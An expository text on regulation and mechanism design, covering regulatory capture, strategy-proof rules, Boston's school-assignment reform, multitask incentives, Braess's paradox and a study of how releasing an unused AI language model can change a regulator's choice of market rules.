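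| Test | Safe products approved (of 30) | Unsafe products approved (of 70) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Firm's test | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Full test | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The regulator decides correctly 70% of the time, the same as it would with no test. The firm's approvals have risen from zero to 60, even though the firm made no false statements and the regulator made no errors in reasoning.

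With the test, the regulator makes as many errors as it would without one, but it now approves 30 unsafe products instead of rejecting 30 safe ones. A regulator that approves products with at least a 50% chance of being safe regards these errors as equally bad, so by its own objective it is no better or worse off. Customers who buy the unsafe products may well consider approving them the worse error.

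Compared with a full test, the firm's test leads to 30 more wrong decisions in 100. I think this is the better comparison whenever the firm could have run the full test at a similar cost. A regulator that could commit to a rule in advance would have refused to approve anything without a full test, and the firm would have run one, since 30 approvals are better than none. If a full test was impossible or very expensive, the comparison with no test is fairer, and the firm's test did no harm by the regulator's standard.

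The regulator in this example is vulnerable because it is too easy to satisfy. If it approved only products at least 90% likely to be safe, the firm would have to design a test that passed about 3 unsafe products instead of 30, and about 97 decisions in 100 would be correct. A regulator that can't credibly promise to be this strict might still delegate the decision to someone who actually is. Tai (2025), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, makes the related argument that an agency's preferences may lead an outside party to produce better information than political leaders could have obtained themselves.

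### An agency that can hide evidence

When a legislature delegates regulation to an agency, the agency may side with the firm. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, study a firm, an agency and a legislature called Congress. Congress wants only to maximise total welfare but has to rely on the agency for information about the firm's technology. The agency sometimes finds proof of how efficient the firm is. The agency can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and claim to have found nothing.

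An efficient firm wants the agency to hide the proof so that the firm can keep its information rent. The firm can offer cash, but Laffont and Tirole consider other favours much more common, such as the prospect of a job in the industry or a promise not to criticise the agency in public. These favours are usually worth less to the agency than they cost the firm.

Suppose that, in the two-cost example, an agency finds proof of the firm's cost half the time, and the firm must spend 2 to give the agency a benefit worth 1. A low-cost firm keeps a rent of 8 if the agency stays silent, so it will offer favours worth up to 4 to the agency. Congress can counter these offers by paying the agency 4 whenever it proves that the firm's cost is low. Congress can also reduce the firm's gain from the agency's silence. If it buys 3 units instead of 4 from a firm that reports high costs without proof, the low-cost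 firm's rent falls to 6 and the agency's reward to 3.

This is Congress's best policy in the example. A corruptible agency is still worth having, since the public gains about 21.6 on average, leaving aside the agency's salary, compared with 20 with no agency and 22.5 with an incorruptible one.

In Laffont and Tirole's own model, the firm can also work to cut its costs, and Congress decides how much of the savings the firm may keep. Letting the firm keep most of the savings gives it a strong incentive to cut costs, but also gives an efficient firm large rents and a good reason to win over the agency. Congress therefore chooses weaker incentives than it would with an honest agency, and the firm makes less effort. The version they published in 1991 has the same result.

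In the model, Congress designs the contracts so that no favours change hands, but the public still loses from the precautions this requires. An investigator who looked only for bribes would therefore miss most of the public's loss. Laffont and Tirole suggest that the collusion people see is only the "tip of the iceberg", and that the rules meant to prevent it are the hidden part.

Laffont and Tirole also find that an interest group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation. The agency can hide evidence but not invent it, so it can help only those who benefit from Congress's ignorance. This explains why industry might have more influence than its money alone would buy. Laffont and Tirole admit that their assumption of a benevolent Congress is too simple.

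### Capture without a bribe

Unlike the previous model, *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) does not require the agency to want something from the firm. A government pays an agency to study a firm's costs but cannot judge the quality of the study. The firm offers the agency a less accurate study for free, and neither has to promise the other anything. The agency passes this study on to the government to save itself the work, and the firm keeps more of its rent because the government knows less.

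In the two-cost example, suppose the agency's study would identify the firm's cost correctly 75% of the time and the firm's study would do so 60% of the time. The agency's study would cut a low-cost firm's expected rent from 8 to about 2.7, while the firm's study would cut it only to about 7.3. The public would gain about 1.3 from the agency's study and less than 0.2 from the firm's, before subtracting the cost of the study.

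If a study costs the agency 1, the government has to spend 1 to get any study, even one done by the firm. Without that payment the agency would pose no threat, and the firm would not volunteer a study that could only reduce its rent. The government therefore pays 1 for information worth less than 0.2 and would do better to close the agency, even though the agency's own study would have been worth its cost.

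The government could instead pay the agency by results, rewarding it when the contract with the firm turns out as an accurate study would predict. But that outcome is only slightly more likely after a 75% accurate study than after a 60% accurate one. In Agrell and Gautier's model, the agency's expected pay would have to rise from 1 to at least 1/(0.75 − 0.60), or about 6.7, before the agency would do its own study, and higher still if the firm could offer bribes. When the firm's study is nearly as good as the agency's, the government is better off accepting the firm's study and allowing for its inaccuracy.

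The regulator knows in equilibrium where the study came from, so it is hardly deceived here. It loses because getting better information would cost more than the information is worth. An auditor paid by the firm it audits has an even stronger reason to accept the firm's version, because it could lose the client by rejecting it.

Agrell and Gautier give several examples of agencies that depend on industry for information. One is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), whose staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100 between 1971 and 2004 while the number of people working under its rules rose from 58 million to 115 million. When OSHA regulated vinyl chloride in 1974, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

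Sweden's energy regulator had to oversee 180 electricity distributors. The government asked it to regulate service quality, and in 2001 it endorsed a voluntary scheme that the distributors' trade association had written. Parliament later pressed the regulator to issue independent rules, but its 2005 proposal still drew on the scheme's structure and the amounts that distributors would pay for interruptions.

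These examples are better evidence that regulators depend on firms for information than that firms manipulate them. Industry may have overestimated the cost of the vinyl chloride rule in good faith, because firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to. The Swedish distributors may simply have written a sensible scheme. Agrell and Gautier report that the gap between industry's estimates and actual costs seems to have narrowed over time, perhaps because firms worried about their credibility.

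The model gives a good reason to fund expertise inside an agency even if the agency rarely uses it. A firm supplies a useful study only if it fears that the agency would otherwise produce a better one. If the agency could learn little on its own, the firm can offer a very inaccurate study or none. This applies wherever a regulated party supplies most of the evidence, as AI developers often do.

### Influence as a reward for information

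Keeping industry at a distance can also deprive the regulator of information, because a firm that can't hope to influence a rule has little reason to spend money on providing it. *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) models this trade-off. In the model, an industry can shift an agency's preferences toward its own either through pure lobbying, which yields only influence, or in a way that also produces information and so reduces uncertainty about what a policy will do.

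Because the industry values influence, it produces more information than it would if the agency could not be influenced. Political leaders who want good policy therefore generally do better with an agency that starts out more hostile to the industry than they are, but can be won over by informative work, than with one that shares their views and never changes its mind. The industry has to supply real information to win the agency over, and the agency's initial hostility offsets some of its shift toward the industry.

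Tai's result and Agrell and Gautier's conflict less than they seem to, because access in Tai's model brings in information that nobody would otherwise have produced, while in soft capture the firm's study replaces a better one. An official deciding whether to let industry contribute should therefore ask what the agency would have found out on its own. Tai illustrates the model with two rulemakings at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which can show what the trade-off looks like but are too few to show how often access improves a rule.

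### Evidence against one's own product

In the models so far, the firm has always wanted the regulator to be lenient. But in 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency for failing to ban a pesticide it considered too dangerous to the environment. Syngenta had once held the patent on that pesticide and been its only seller.

In *For Safety or Profit?*, Perlman (2019) explains why a company would release information that leads a regulator to ban its own product. When a patent expires, other firms can sell cheap generic copies, so the original maker earns little from the product. If the regulator then bans it, farmers have to buy a substitute, and the original maker may sell a more expensive one that is still under patent. The ban costs the company little and removes its generic competitors. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs for a similar reason,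 but it had to invest in new technology, while the firms Perlman describes only have to release information.

Perlman sets out a formal model of when firms will seek stricter standards on their own products, then tests it on two decades of American rules. *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains*, a 2019 research brief from Princeton's Woodrow Wilson School, describes the data. They cover changes between 1996 and 2015 in tolerances, the maximum amounts of pesticide residue that may remain on food, along with companies' public requests to change the rules. Perlman reports three main findings:

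- Standards routinely became stricter on older, less lucrative products.
- Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes in tolerances, even after she accounted for each pesticide's main safety characteristics.
- Companies lobbied for stricter tolerances on their own less profitable products.

Perlman also read decades of congressional testimony. She found that innovative companies had pushed for regulatory institutions that would make it easier to eliminate older products systematically. Eliminating those products removed the generic competition.

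This is good evidence that firms use safety rules for profit. The petitions are public, and it is hard to think of another reason a company would so consistently oppose the products that earn it the least. The pattern is weaker evidence that the rules were wrong. Older pesticides may be more dangerous in ways that a list of main safety characteristics leaves out, and a company can have a selfish reason to report a real hazard.

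If the hazard is real, a fully informed regulator might also have chosen the ban. In that case, the public suffers less from the ban than from the company's earlier silence, when the patent was still valuable and the company had a strong incentive to withhold bad results. A regulator that knew a study existed could treat the silence as a bad sign or demand the results, but a regulator that doesn't know about the study can do neither.

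### Hidden technologies

Firms can also hide which options exist. Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, consider an agent who knows which technologies are available and may show a principal, such as a regulator, only some of them. The agent can't invent technologies, and once it reveals one, everybody can see what it would do. The regulator is therefore never wrong about the options it sees, but it may not see all of them.

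Gan and Li begin with a regulator that knows exactly what technology the agent has but can't use it without the agent's cooperation. In the example of the 100 products, suppose the regulator knows that the firm owns a perfect test. It can announce that it will reject every product unless the firm uses that test. The firm gets 30 approvals if it complies and none if it doesn't, so it complies. Gan and Li prove that a threat of this kind is the best policy in general, and they conclude that control of the technology alone gives the agent "very minimal power". The regulator gets its favourite outcome as long as the agent prefers that outcome to the worst punishment the regulator could impose without the agent's help.

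The result requires the regulator to commit to its threat. Suppose the firm ignores the threat and offers a test that is right 80% of the time, for safe and unsafe products alike. The test passes 24 safe products and 14 unsafe ones. The regulator would rather approve these 38 than reject everything, and a firm that expects the regulator to give in will keep the perfect test hidden. A regulator that can impose only mild punishments is also in a weak position, even if it always keeps its word.

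Hiding is more effective when the regulator doesn't know which test the firm has. A firm with the perfect test gets 30 approvals if it uses that test and 38 if it pretends that its best test is the 80% one. To remove the incentive to pretend, the regulator must allow the same number of approvals in both cases. If it allows 30, it must reject 8 products that passed the 80% test, even though each is more likely than not to be safe. If it allows 38, it must let a firm with the perfect test sell 8 unsafe products. Allowing 30 is better unless the chance that the firm has the perfect test is below about 21%.

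Gan and Li find the same pattern whenever the possible sets of technologies are nested, meaning that a more capable agent has everything a less capable one has and more. Over some ranges of capability, the regulator can act as if it knew everything, but over the others it has to treat better and worse proposals alike and sometimes can't make full use of what an agent has shown it. This may be why some regulators apply one standard authorisation process to firms with very different abilities, a practice outsiders could easily mistake for laziness.

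Having more technologies of its own to fall back on never hurts the regulator and may help it. Public research into testing methods could therefore improve what firms disclose, even if the regulator never runs the tests itself.

In this model, the regulator also never loses on average when agents acquire more technologies. Gan and Li's regulator decides which technologies anyone may use and commits to its response before the agent reveals them. The regulator had less control in the Poisoned Apple effect, where a new language model left it with a less fair bargaining market. Alice could use the model as soon as she had released it, and the regulator could only choose rules under which she wouldn't want to use it.

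## Why few rules are proof against strategic behaviour

A regulator that expects firms to act strategically might look for a rule under which honesty is their best strategy. Such rules are easy to write, but finding one that also achieves what the regulator wants is much harder.

### Truthful rules and what they assume

The basic result is the revelation principle. For any rule and any equilibrium the parties reach under it, there is another rule with the same outcome under which the parties only have to report their private information, and reporting it honestly is an equilibrium.

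The piano sale, in which Erika and Peter trade at the price halfway between their bids, shows why few rules are proof against strategic behaviour. In equilibrium, Peter bids two-thirds of his valuation plus 1/12, and Erika bids two-thirds of hers plus 1/4. When the piano is worth 0.9 to him and 0.3 to her, he bids about 0.68, she bids about 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57.

Suppose a mediator asks for their valuations and promises to work out those bids for them. Peter has no reason to understate his 0.9, because the mediator already lowers it by the best amount. Both tell the truth, but they pay the same price and miss the same sales as before, because the strategic behaviour is now part of the rule.

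The principle is still useful because anyone searching for the best rule needs to compare only rules that give the parties no reason to lie. But it assumes that the designer knows what the parties can do and can commit to the rule, and that the parties do not collude.

An option that the designer doesn't know about can make lying profitable. In the earlier example of a firm whose units cost either 2 or 4, the regulator's best policy gave a low-cost firm a profit of 8 for telling the truth, the same as it could earn by lying. Suppose the firm can make only 8 units and finds a foreign buyer who will pay 3 each for any that the regulator doesn't take. If it claims high costs, it earns 8 from selling 4 units to the regulator and another 4 from selling the other 4 units abroad. Lying now earns it 12, so the policy no longer induces it to tell the truth.

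Doval and Skreta (2020) point out in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* that under a standard truthful rule, the designer, here the regulator, learns the agent's private information exactly. If the regulator cannot commit to how it will use this information, a firm that expects the regulator to use it against the firm later may prefer to lie, as the able firm does under the ratchet effect.

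Doval and Skreta work out what replaces the revelation principle when the designer can commit to terms for only one period at a time. The agent still reports truthfully, but privately, to the mechanism. The designer sees only the current outcome and a correct but possibly vague belief about the agent, such as "60% likely to be able". The rule must also satisfy the constraint that whatever the designer does next is its best choice given that belief.

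Vagueness can protect a firm, because a regulator that is unsure whether the firm is able may leave its charge unchanged. But the regulator then learns less, and the protection works only if the regulator cannot look at the original report, which is hard to ensure when it holds the file.

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no one can gain by lying on their own, whatever others report. Such a rule can still fail when people collude. Suppose Erika owns a piano, and a regulator wants it to go to Peter whenever he values it more than she does. If the piano is sold, the regulator charges Peter the value Erika reports, pays Erika the value Peter reports, and covers any difference. Neither can change their own price by lying, so honesty is best whatever the other does. But if the two talk beforehand, they can agree that Peter will report 1 and Erika 0. Peter then gets the piano for nothing,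 and the regulator pays Erika 1.

### Two impossibility theorems

The mediator's rule for the piano is truthful in a weaker sense than the subsidised one, because it works only if each party expects the other to be honest and the mediator knows how valuations are spread. A regulator would usually prefer a strategy-proof rule. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that few voting rules are strategy-proof.

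Their theorem concerns rules that take a ranking of a finite list of options from each voter and always pick a single winner, with nothing left to chance. Voters may hold any ranking. If at least three options can win, the rule must have one of two defects:

- It is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite among the options that can win.
- It is manipulable, meaning that in at least one situation some voter can get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking.

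Suppose a regulator asks three firms to rank four technical standards and gives each standard 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second, 1 for a third and none for a fourth. Firm 1 honestly ranks them A, B, C, D. Firms 2 and 3 both rank them C, B, D, A. Standard C wins, although Firm 1 prefers B. If Firm 1 instead submits B, A, D, C, then B wins.

| Standard | Points if all are honest | Points if Firm 1 misreports |
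|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The regulator could change the points, but some other set of rankings would then give somebody a reason to lie. The theorem doesn't show how often such situations arise, and to exploit this one, Firm 1 needs a good idea of how the others will vote.

Satterthwaite and Roger Myerson proved a related result about trade in 1983, in *Efficient mechanisms for bilateral trading*. A buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item. The valuations are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges, so neither party can be sure that a sale is worthwhile. No rule can then ensure all three of these in equilibrium: the two trade whenever the buyer values the item more, neither expects to lose by taking part, and nobody else has to put in money.

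The subsidised piano sale meets every requirement except the last. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the subsidy would average 1/6, which equals the average gain from making every worthwhile trade. Without outside money, no rule can achieve more than 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. The simple halfway rule achieves this when both sides use the bids described above, so the sales that Erika and Peter miss don't show that the rule is badly designed.

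Both theorems apply even to a benevolent regulator with unlimited computing power, because it needs information that only other people have, and they choose what to tell it.

Both theorems depend on assumptions that don't hold for some regulators. Suppose three firms want pollution limits of 10, 20 and 40, and each prefers limits closer to its own ideal. If the regulator adopts the middle answer, 20, the firm that wants 40 gains nothing by asking for 100. It could move the limit only by asking for less than 20, which would make it worse off. This rule is strategy-proof because the firms can have only some of the possible rankings of the limits. But the regulator can only pick the middle of what the firms want. If the safe limit is 5, the rule still sets the limit at 20, so the firms' honesty doesn't help the public.

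### How Boston assigned school places

A better-known escape comes from schools. From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned pupils by a rule meant to give as many as possible their first choice. Each school first considered only the pupils who had listed it first, and admitted them in order of priority until it was full. Pupils had higher priority if, for example, they had a brother or sister at the school or lived nearby, and a lottery broke ties. Schools with places left then considered pupils who had listed them second, and so on.

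Suppose three schools, A, B and C, have one place each, and three pupils, Leo, Maya and Nora, all prefer A to B and B to C. School A's order of priority is Leo, Maya, Nora, and school B's is Nora, Maya, Leo. If all three families are honest, Leo gets A. Nora and Maya then ask for B, and Nora gets it because she has priority. Maya goes to C.

Maya's family can do better by listing B first. Nobody else asks for B in the first round, so Maya gets it. Nora had the strongest claim to B but lost it by honestly listing A first. She fails to get A, finds that B is full and ends up at C, the school she likes least.

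Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, pupils apply to their first-choice school, and each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and each school compares them with those it has already provisionally accepted. Places become final only when the rejections stop.

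If Maya lists B first under this rule, B holds a place for her but gives it to Nora after A rejects Nora. Maya then applies to A, is rejected because Leo has priority there, and goes to C.

| Rule | All three honest | Maya lists B first |
|---|---|---|
| Boston's old rule | Leo A, Nora B, Maya C | Leo A, Maya B, Nora C |
| Deferred acceptance | Leo A, Nora B, Maya C | Leo A, Nora B, Maya C |

Under deferred acceptance, a pupil no longer loses her claim on other schools by listing a popular school first, and the mechanism is strategy-proof for pupils in general. It is not strategy-proof for schools, but Boston's schools could not misreport their priorities because the city set them.

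Some families understood the old rule well. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) quotes the minutes of the West Zone Parents Group, which advised members either to put a less popular school first or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. The city's own guide suggested that parents consider less popular schools. At the Lyndon elementary school, which had 50 places, 151 pupils listed the school first and 45 listed it second. Those 45 wasted their second choice, because the first-choice applicants were bound to fill the school.

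Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for this mistake because it is one of the few they could identify without knowing what families really wanted. Of the 15,135 pupils they studied, 19% listed two schools that were certain to fill with first-choice applicants. Of these, 27% got none of the schools they listed, and about 8% of those pupils would have got one by leaving out the second school. These figures surely understate the effect of the rule, because they count only one kind of mistake.

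The rule's failure was also hard to see. Depending on the grade, between 77% and 86% of pupils got the school they had listed first, but these included pupils whose families had played safe and listed a school they wanted less. Boston's officials asked to see evidence of strategic behaviour in their own data, and the analysis persuaded them. In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended a change so that families could list their true choices without harming their chances. He added that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well. The Boston School Committee voted for deferred acceptance that July. Medical schemes in several regions of the United Kingdom had used rules similar to Boston's old one since the 1960s. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues report in *The Boston Public School Match* that each scheme was abandoned after participants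 gamed it.

Boston had to accept that two students might each prefer the other's school. Suppose that Leo now prefers B to A, while everything else stays the same. Leo asks for B, and Maya and Nora ask for A, which keeps Maya and rejects Nora. Nora then asks for B, which takes her in place of Leo. Leo then asks for A, which takes him in place of Maya, and Maya ends up at C. Leo and Nora would each prefer the other's school. If they swapped, Maya would still be at C, but she could complain that Nora had taken A despite having lower priority there than she does.

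Top trading cycles, another rule that is strategy-proof for pupils, would let Leo and Nora trade their priorities. A community task force had recommended it, but Payzant argued that some priorities, such as the one for siblings, should not be tradable.

The strategic families also lost an advantage. In June 2005 the leader of the West Zone Parents Group spoke against the change at a public hearing. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) shows that every strategic pupil does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old rule as under deferred acceptance.

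In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) find that in large markets where many pupils share the same priority, many honest pupils and many strategic ones prefer the old rule, while many of each prefer deferred acceptance. Asking for a popular school was risky under the old rule, so it favoured families that wanted the school badly. Under a strategy-proof rule, a family's ranking cannot show how much more it wants one school than another.

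### Rewarding what a regulator can measure

Boston needed honest answers, but most regulators also need firms to do something, and they can often measure only part of it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found that a strong reward for the measured part can draw effort away from the rest.

Suppose a firm has ten safety engineers. They can work on reducing minor accidents, which the regulator counts, or on preventing rare disasters, which it can't measure. The public benefit is the number of engineers on one task multiplied by the number on the other. The engineers cost the firm the same on either task, so without a bonus it is willing to split them evenly when the regulator asks, which gives a benefit of 5 × 5 = 25. If the regulator offers even a small bonus for reducing minor accidents, the firm moves all ten engineers to that task and the benefit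 falls to zero.

A rational regulator that foresees this will offer no bonus, even if it counts minor accidents perfectly. In less extreme cases it will offer a weaker bonus than it would if minor accidents were all that mattered. Holmström and Milgrom suggest that this is why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage instead of rewarding the few things an employer can measure well.

The argument relies on the tasks competing for the same effort, since a bonus does no such damage if work on minor accidents also helps to prevent disasters. It also relies on the firm being willing to do useful work without a reward. If the firm would otherwise employ no safety engineers, a crude bonus may be better than none. The regulator could also require separate teams for the two tasks, so that a bonus for one team did not draw engineers away from the other.

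Hiding some of the criteria may allow stronger rewards. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer consider an agent that knows more about its tasks than the principal does. Suppose the regulator can now measure work on both tasks, but the firm finds one slightly easier and the regulator doesn't know which. If the regulator pays 1 per engineer for either task, the firm puts all ten engineers on the easier one.

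Suppose the regulator instead promises to pay 2 per engineer for only one of the two tasks, and to reveal which one only after the work is done. If each task is equally likely to be chosen, a firm that puts all its engineers on one task gets either 20 or nothing. If it splits them evenly, it gets 10 for certain. A firm that dislikes risk will therefore split them roughly evenly without being told to.

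Ederer, Holden and Meyer show that a scheme of this kind can outperform the best transparent one when the principal has a strong enough need for balance between the tasks. But it exposes the agent to more risk for the same effort, and the agent will want compensation. The scheme also depends on secrecy, since a firm that learned early which task would be rewarded would move all its engineers to it. Nor can the scheme encourage work that the regulator cannot measure.

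A regulator that uses deferred acceptance can publish every detail of its rule without losing anything. If a regulator hides its criteria, even an honest firm has to guess what will count. A regulator can therefore more easily justify keeping secret which of several known duties it will inspect than keeping secret what those duties are.

### When an extra option does harm

Giving the parties a new option can lead to a worse equilibrium, even if the option is free and nobody has to use it. The best-known example is a road network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

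Suppose 4,000 drivers want to travel from Start to End. They can go through town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. On the route through B, the wide road comes first and the narrow one second. In equilibrium the drivers split evenly, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city then opens a free shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow. A narrow road carrying all 4,000 drivers takes 40 minutes, still less than the 45 minutes on a wide one, so everyone uses the shortcut and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85.

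A free road now adds 15 minutes a day to every driver's travel time, although each driver chooses a route sensibly. They would all be better off if the city closed the road, but no driver can get the same benefit by avoiding it alone. In networks like this one, where travel times rise linearly with traffic, a new road can increase total travel time by at most a third.

This harm involves no manipulation, since nobody gains from the shortcut, and a city that foresaw the result would not have opened it. An option can also help one party at another's expense, even if nobody uses it.

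Suppose two manufacturers must each choose a plug design, X or Y. If both choose X, the first earns 3 and the second 1. If both choose Y, the first earns 1 and the second 3. If they choose different designs, neither earns anything. Both choosing X is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing Y, and the game gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Now suppose the first manufacturer can publicly burn 1.5 before the two choose. If it burned the money and then chose Y, it would lose at least 0.5, so it would do better to burn nothing. The second manufacturer can work this out, so it would respond to the burning by choosing X, and the first would end up with 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. That is more than the first could earn by burning nothing and choosing Y, so if it burns nothing, it must also be planning to choose X. The second manufacturer therefore chooses X too, and the first earns 3 without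 burning anything.

*Strategy additions and equilibrium selection* (Samuelson, 1990) starts from examples of this kind and proves a much more general result. If no player chooses at random in an equilibrium, adding at most one option per player, with suitable payoffs, can always make that equilibrium the only outcome left after players repeatedly rule out options that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

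The theorem lets whoever adds the options choose their payoffs, which real inventors can rarely do. The process of elimination takes at most two steps, but players must still trust one another to reason this way. A manufacturer that saw its rival burn money might conclude that the rival was foolish. Shapira and colleagues, who treat each new AI model as an added option, note that results like those of Braess and Samuelson show such effects are possible but not how common they are.

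## Simulated markets in which an unused AI model changes the rules

Shapira and colleagues estimated how often a new option changes the outcome when nobody designed it to do so. They took the results of games that AI language models had already played against one another, made one more model available at a time, and worked out how a regulator would change the rules. Their paper first appeared in January 2026, and the August version revises both the method and the definition of the effect.

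### Thirteen models and three games

The payoffs come from *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark originally built to compare how language models behave in economic situations. In it, 13 models played about 80,100 games. Each game has two players, Alice and Bob, and belongs to one of three families.

| Game | What the players do | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that may lose value with each delay | How close the split is to half each | How much of the value is left when they agree |
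| Negotiation | Take turns naming a price for Alice's product | How close the price is to the midpoint of their two valuations | Whether they trade when, and only when, Bob values the product more |
| Persuasion | Alice, who knows the product's quality, tries to sell it to Bob at a fixed price in each of 20 rounds | Share of bad products that Bob turns down | Share of good products that Bob buys |

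In bargaining and negotiation, a failure to agree counts as perfectly fair because both players gain nothing. A regulator that maximises fairness may therefore favour rules under which the players often gain nothing.

The games cover 1,320 configurations, each of which combines a set of rules with a set of circumstances. In bargaining, the rules determine whether each player knows how much delay costs the other, whether they may send messages with their offers, and whether they have 12 rounds or a large number that they don't know. That makes eight sets of rules. The circumstances are 48 combinations of the size of the sum and each player's cost of delay. Negotiation has twelve sets of rules and persuasion has eight.

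The rules had different effects in different games. Messages made bargaining fairer and more efficient on average, but in persuasion they led buyers to accept more bad products and fewer good ones. No model was best at everything, and a model's results depended heavily on its opponent. This matters for the regulator because if one model were always best, both players would use it and most releases would change nothing.

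### How the regulator responds

In the simulation, Alice and Bob each choose a model to play for them. If four models are available, there are 16 possible pairings, and the data include both players' average payoffs in each pairing under every set of rules. A program called Gambit uses these payoffs to find the equilibria, including any in which a player chooses between models at random. The regulator adopts the rules whose equilibria have the highest average score.

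Shapira and colleagues then add a fifth model, which both players may use, and repeat the whole calculation. They count the release as a Poisoned Apple event if it meets three conditions:

- the regulator switches to different rules;
- one player's payoff rises and the other's falls;
- neither player ever uses the new model in equilibrium under the new rules.

This regulator has a much easier job than those in the earlier models. It knows every payoff, and the players truthfully disclose their costs of delay if it orders them to. In the persuasion game, it can also decide whether Alice faces one buyer for all 20 rounds or a new one each time, which few real regulators could do. Any loss it suffers after a release therefore comes from the change in what Alice and Bob can do, not from private information.

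### The bargaining example

The earlier example of Alice's release comes from a bargaining market with four available models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.3 70B. The fairest rules allow messages, give the players 12 rounds and keep each player's cost of delay private. Alice uses Llama 3.3 70B and Bob uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Alice then releases another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the old rules she would use it herself. The regulator responds by making both players' costs of delay public. Alice switches to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Bob switches to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and nobody uses Gemini 1.5 Pro.

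| Situation | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| After the release, old rules | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| After the release, new rules | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

After the switch, Bob loses 0.04 instead of the 0.10 he would have lost under the old rules. The switch also reduces the value lost to delay or failed talks from 0.09 to 0.02. The fairness score doesn't reflect most of this waste because it measures how the players divide the money, not how much is left.

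Alice gains from releasing the model whether or not the regulator responds. The release alone would give her 0.02, and the regulator's response gives her another 0.01. A promise never to change the rules would therefore not have deterred her, and it would have left Bob worse off. To deter her, the regulator would have to commit to rules that left her with less than 0.49 after a release. Such rules may not exist. If they do, and Alice released the model anyway, the regulator would have to accept a fairness score of at most 0.990, and probably lower.

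Most of Alice's gain therefore has little to do with influencing the regulator. A release that benefited her only if the regulator reacted to it would be a clearer case of manipulation.

### Why the regulator's score usually falls

In a Poisoned Apple event, the regulator normally ends up with a lower score than it had before the release. Let S be the set of models available before the release and S′ the same set with the new model added. The regulator moves from rules m₀ to rules m₁. It could have chosen m₁ before the release, so m₁ can't have scored higher than m₀ then. Nobody uses the new model under m₁, so if Alice and Bob behave there as they would have before the release, the score of m₁ hasn't changed. Therefore:

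V(S′, m₁) = V(S, m₁) ≤ V(S, m₀)

An earlier version of the paper gives the fairness scores of all eight sets of rules in the bargaining example.

| Rules | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's choice before | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Regulator's choice after | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Others | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| | 0.974 | 0.959 |
| | 0.965 | 0.965 |
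| | 0.962 | 0.962 |

The regulator's final choice scored 0.990 all along. The release made its first choice worse and left the second as it was.

The exception arises when m₁ has several equilibria. Any equilibrium under m₁ in which nobody uses the new model must have existed before the release, because removing an unused option gives nobody a reason to change. But the release can still destroy other equilibria under m₁ by giving a player a better option.

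Suppose m₁ has two equilibria before the release, with scores of 1.00 and 0.80. The regulator averages them to 0.90 and prefers m₀, which scores 0.95. Once the new model is released, the lower-scoring equilibrium disappears because Alice would do better there by using the new model. The other equilibrium remains because neither player wants to use the new model there. m₁ now scores 1.00, so the regulator switches to it. The release raises the regulator's score by 0.05, even though nobody uses the new model. This is still a Poisoned Apple event if one player gains and the other loses.

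Shapira and colleagues find that the regulator's score tends to rise when somebody uses the new model and to fall when nobody does. The second half of this pattern follows largely from logic, because an unused model can't raise the score unless it removes an equilibrium. A similar pattern would therefore appear in almost any data.

### How often it happens

Shapira and colleagues tried all 53,079 possible releases, each of which adds one of the 13 models to a set of at least two others. After 43% to 53% of them, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best available. So a regulator that leaves its rules alone after a release would have the wrong ones about half the time, at least by its own estimates.

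Poisoned Apple events made up as much as about 30% of the releases that raised one player's payoff and lowered the other's. The rate was 25.0% in bargaining and 12.8% in negotiation when the regulator maximised fairness, and 18.3% in persuasion when it maximised efficiency. As shares of all releases, these figures would be lower, because some releases help both players, hurt both or change nothing.

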